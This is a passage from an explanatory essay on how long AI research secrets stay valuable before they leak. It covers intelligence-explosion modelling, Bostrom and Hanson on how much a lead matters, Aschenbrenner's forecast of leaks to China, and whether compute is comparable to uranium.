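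Nobody knows whether research will speed up this much. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no additional chips or human researchers. For that to happen, AI has to take over research tasks quickly enough, and each doubling of cumulative research effort has to more than double the amount of research a chip can do. Tadepalli's central estimate is that each doubling of effort produces 1.07 doublings of research per chip, barely above the threshold of one, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Progress kept accelerating in 49 percent of the simulations.

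The outcome depended most on the rate of efficiency progress. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of rates produced a self-sustaining acceleration, while 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth did. If *a* is high, secrets are worth more today and research is more likely to accelerate, which could make secrets worth even more.

Tadepalli's model leaves out the chips needed for experiments and training, which could be the real limit. Epoch AI's reviewer expects chips to be a strong limit and gives only about a 15 percent chance of a 100,000-fold improvement in a single year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes another possible limit, that research may not divide neatly among ever more virtual researchers. But a fivefold speed-up is a much weaker assumption than runaway growth, and could happen even if the acceleration later faded.

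### Bostrom and Hanson on leads

How much a lead of a few months matters depends on how fast AI is advancing. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom argued that a leading project could gain a decisive advantage if the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable systems was short compared with its lead. A project with a four-month lead would finish a two-month transition before the next project started, but would be only a sixth of the way through a two-year transition by then. Bostrom's table of past technology races suggested that leads of a few months to a few years were normal, so he thought one project would probably pull away if the transition took days or weeks, and that several would develop side by side if it took many years.

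By this reasoning, the leak lag matters mainly in the middle of that range. If the transition takes one week, a secret that leaks after a month has lasted long enough. If it takes ten years, extending secrecy from four months to eight would change little. But if it takes six months, the same extension could determine whether a rival takes part at all.

The economist Robin Hanson expects advances to spread. In a debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that began in 2008, he argued that progress comes mostly from many modest improvements by many groups, which copy, buy and trade with one another. He concluded that a project that tried to do everything alone would fall behind the rest of the world. He pointed to earlier transitions such as the Industrial Revolution, in which the pioneers gained a great deal but others soon learned from them.

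They disagree partly about whether AI advances through a few large insights or many small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives some support to the first view. It estimates that the move to the transformer and the adoption of the Chinchilla scaling laws account for most of the efficiency gains from 2017 to 2023. However, Google and DeepMind published both, so large insights can also spread quickly.

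Recent competition looks more like what Hanson expected. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, first place on Epoch AI's index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model has held it for about seven weeks. But this is weak evidence against Bostrom's argument, which was about a faster transition that has not clearly begun.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

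In June 2024, Aschenbrenner predicted that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The 24 months ended in June 2026.

He described security at the leading companies as little better than that of a typical start-up. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets and that researchers talked about them at parties. Friends had told him that the Chinese company ByteDance emailed almost everyone named on Google's Gemini paper to offer them jobs. He also cited the indictment of Linwei Ding, who allegedly got around Google's monitoring by pasting files into Apple's Notes application and saving them as PDFs.

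Situational Awareness estimates that the secrets are worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more computing power. It assumes that methods improve by half an order of magnitude (a factor of 3.2) a year, so the secrets would have to be kept for two to four years to be worth that much. Aschenbrenner expected American companies to be years ahead if they guarded their methods, and he thought new kinds of training would add to the gains. At the same rate, a secret kept for four months would give a factor of only 1.5.

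No public evidence shows that China stole a key AI method between June 2024 and June 2026. The forecast could still be right, because a successful theft might stay hidden for years, as Fuchs's did. At least one advance of the kind he had in mind did reach China early. He had named reinforcement learning as part of the next breakthrough, and seven months after his essay DeepSeek released R1, which was trained with it. But DeepSeek published its own account of the training, and nobody has shown that it stole the method.

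The forecast is also hard to test against the gap between American and Chinese models. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leaders, but they could have done so either by obtaining the secrets or by working out the methods themselves. The rapid changes at the top of Epoch AI's index somewhat favour the second explanation. Most of the companies that overtook one another there are American, so Chinese espionage can't explain why they stayed close, although gossip and recruitment might.

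In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds Aschenbrenner's forecasts about computing and energy more convincing than those about politics. Dubach notes that commercial deals and looser export controls went against the security response Aschenbrenner had predicted.

Aschenbrenner thought leaks were avoidable, because only dozens of people at a company needed to know in detail how a given breakthrough worked, and the company could vet and monitor them. He cited quantitative trading firms, which keep their advantage even though an employee could give away enough in an hour's conversation to destroy it. These firms are a useful counterexample to the idea that simple secrets always leak, but the comparison is imperfect because an AI company, unlike a trading firm, has to let millions of customers query its product.

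### Is compute the new uranium?

The Soviet Union had a detailed design for the atomic bomb in 1945 but needed four more years to build one, mostly to obtain uranium and make plutonium. If chips limit AI development in the same way, a rival that has stolen every method will still have to wait for hardware.

In the short run, the comparison between uranium and advanced chips is a good one because both are physical goods that governments can count and withhold. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) describes control over computing power as a way for states to limit their rivals' progress. It adds that researchers need chips to discover and test new methods. Soviet scientists similarly needed some plutonium before they could study it.

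Chips also affect how much a rival gains from a stolen method. In experiments that Epoch AI describes, replacing an older design with a modern transformer made training 6.3 times as efficient at a very small scale and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as much computing power. A rival with few chips may therefore gain much less from the same secret than the secret's owner does.

The comparison weakens over time because the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling. Bomb designers learned to use less plutonium, but physics sets a minimum. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. At a = 3, a developer with a tenth of the necessary chips could reach the same ability after 25 months without buying any more. With chip performance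 per dollar also doubling every two years, a budget that initially covered a tenth of the necessary chips would be enough after about 19 months.

By then, the leader will have better models. Pilz and colleagues note that the same improvements that spread older abilities also help the largest investors train better models, so they keep their advantage. Export controls can therefore preserve a lead in the best models for much longer than they can keep a rival from gaining a particular dangerous ability. A group that wanted help with a biological weapon might not need the best model, just as a country in 1949 did not need the best bomb to deter its enemies.

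A spy could steal the design of an atomic bomb but not the plutonium, whereas a thief who copies an AI model's weights gets the result of all the computing that went into training it. Aschenbrenner compares this to the Nazis receiving an exact duplicate of every bomb made at Los Alamos. The thief would still need chips to run the model, but occasional use requires far fewer than training.

Aschenbrenner draws a different lesson from nuclear history, that secrecy about a single measurement can matter. In 1940, Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish his finding that graphite could work in a reactor. The German physicist Walther Bothe then measured graphite incorrectly, and the German project pursued scarce heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner considers this decisive. Historians have disputed that, because other German scientists suspected that impurities had spoiled Bothe's result and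 the project had many other problems. Still, the episode shows that a secret can be worth far more than a^L if knowing it would have kept a rival from pursuing the wrong approach.

Chips may also turn out to be less scarce than they look, as uranium did. Chinese companies can smuggle chips, rent them through cloud services abroad or wait for domestic factories to improve. Epoch AI thinks these routes are unlikely to close much of the gap in the next two or three years, but is much less certain about the period after that.
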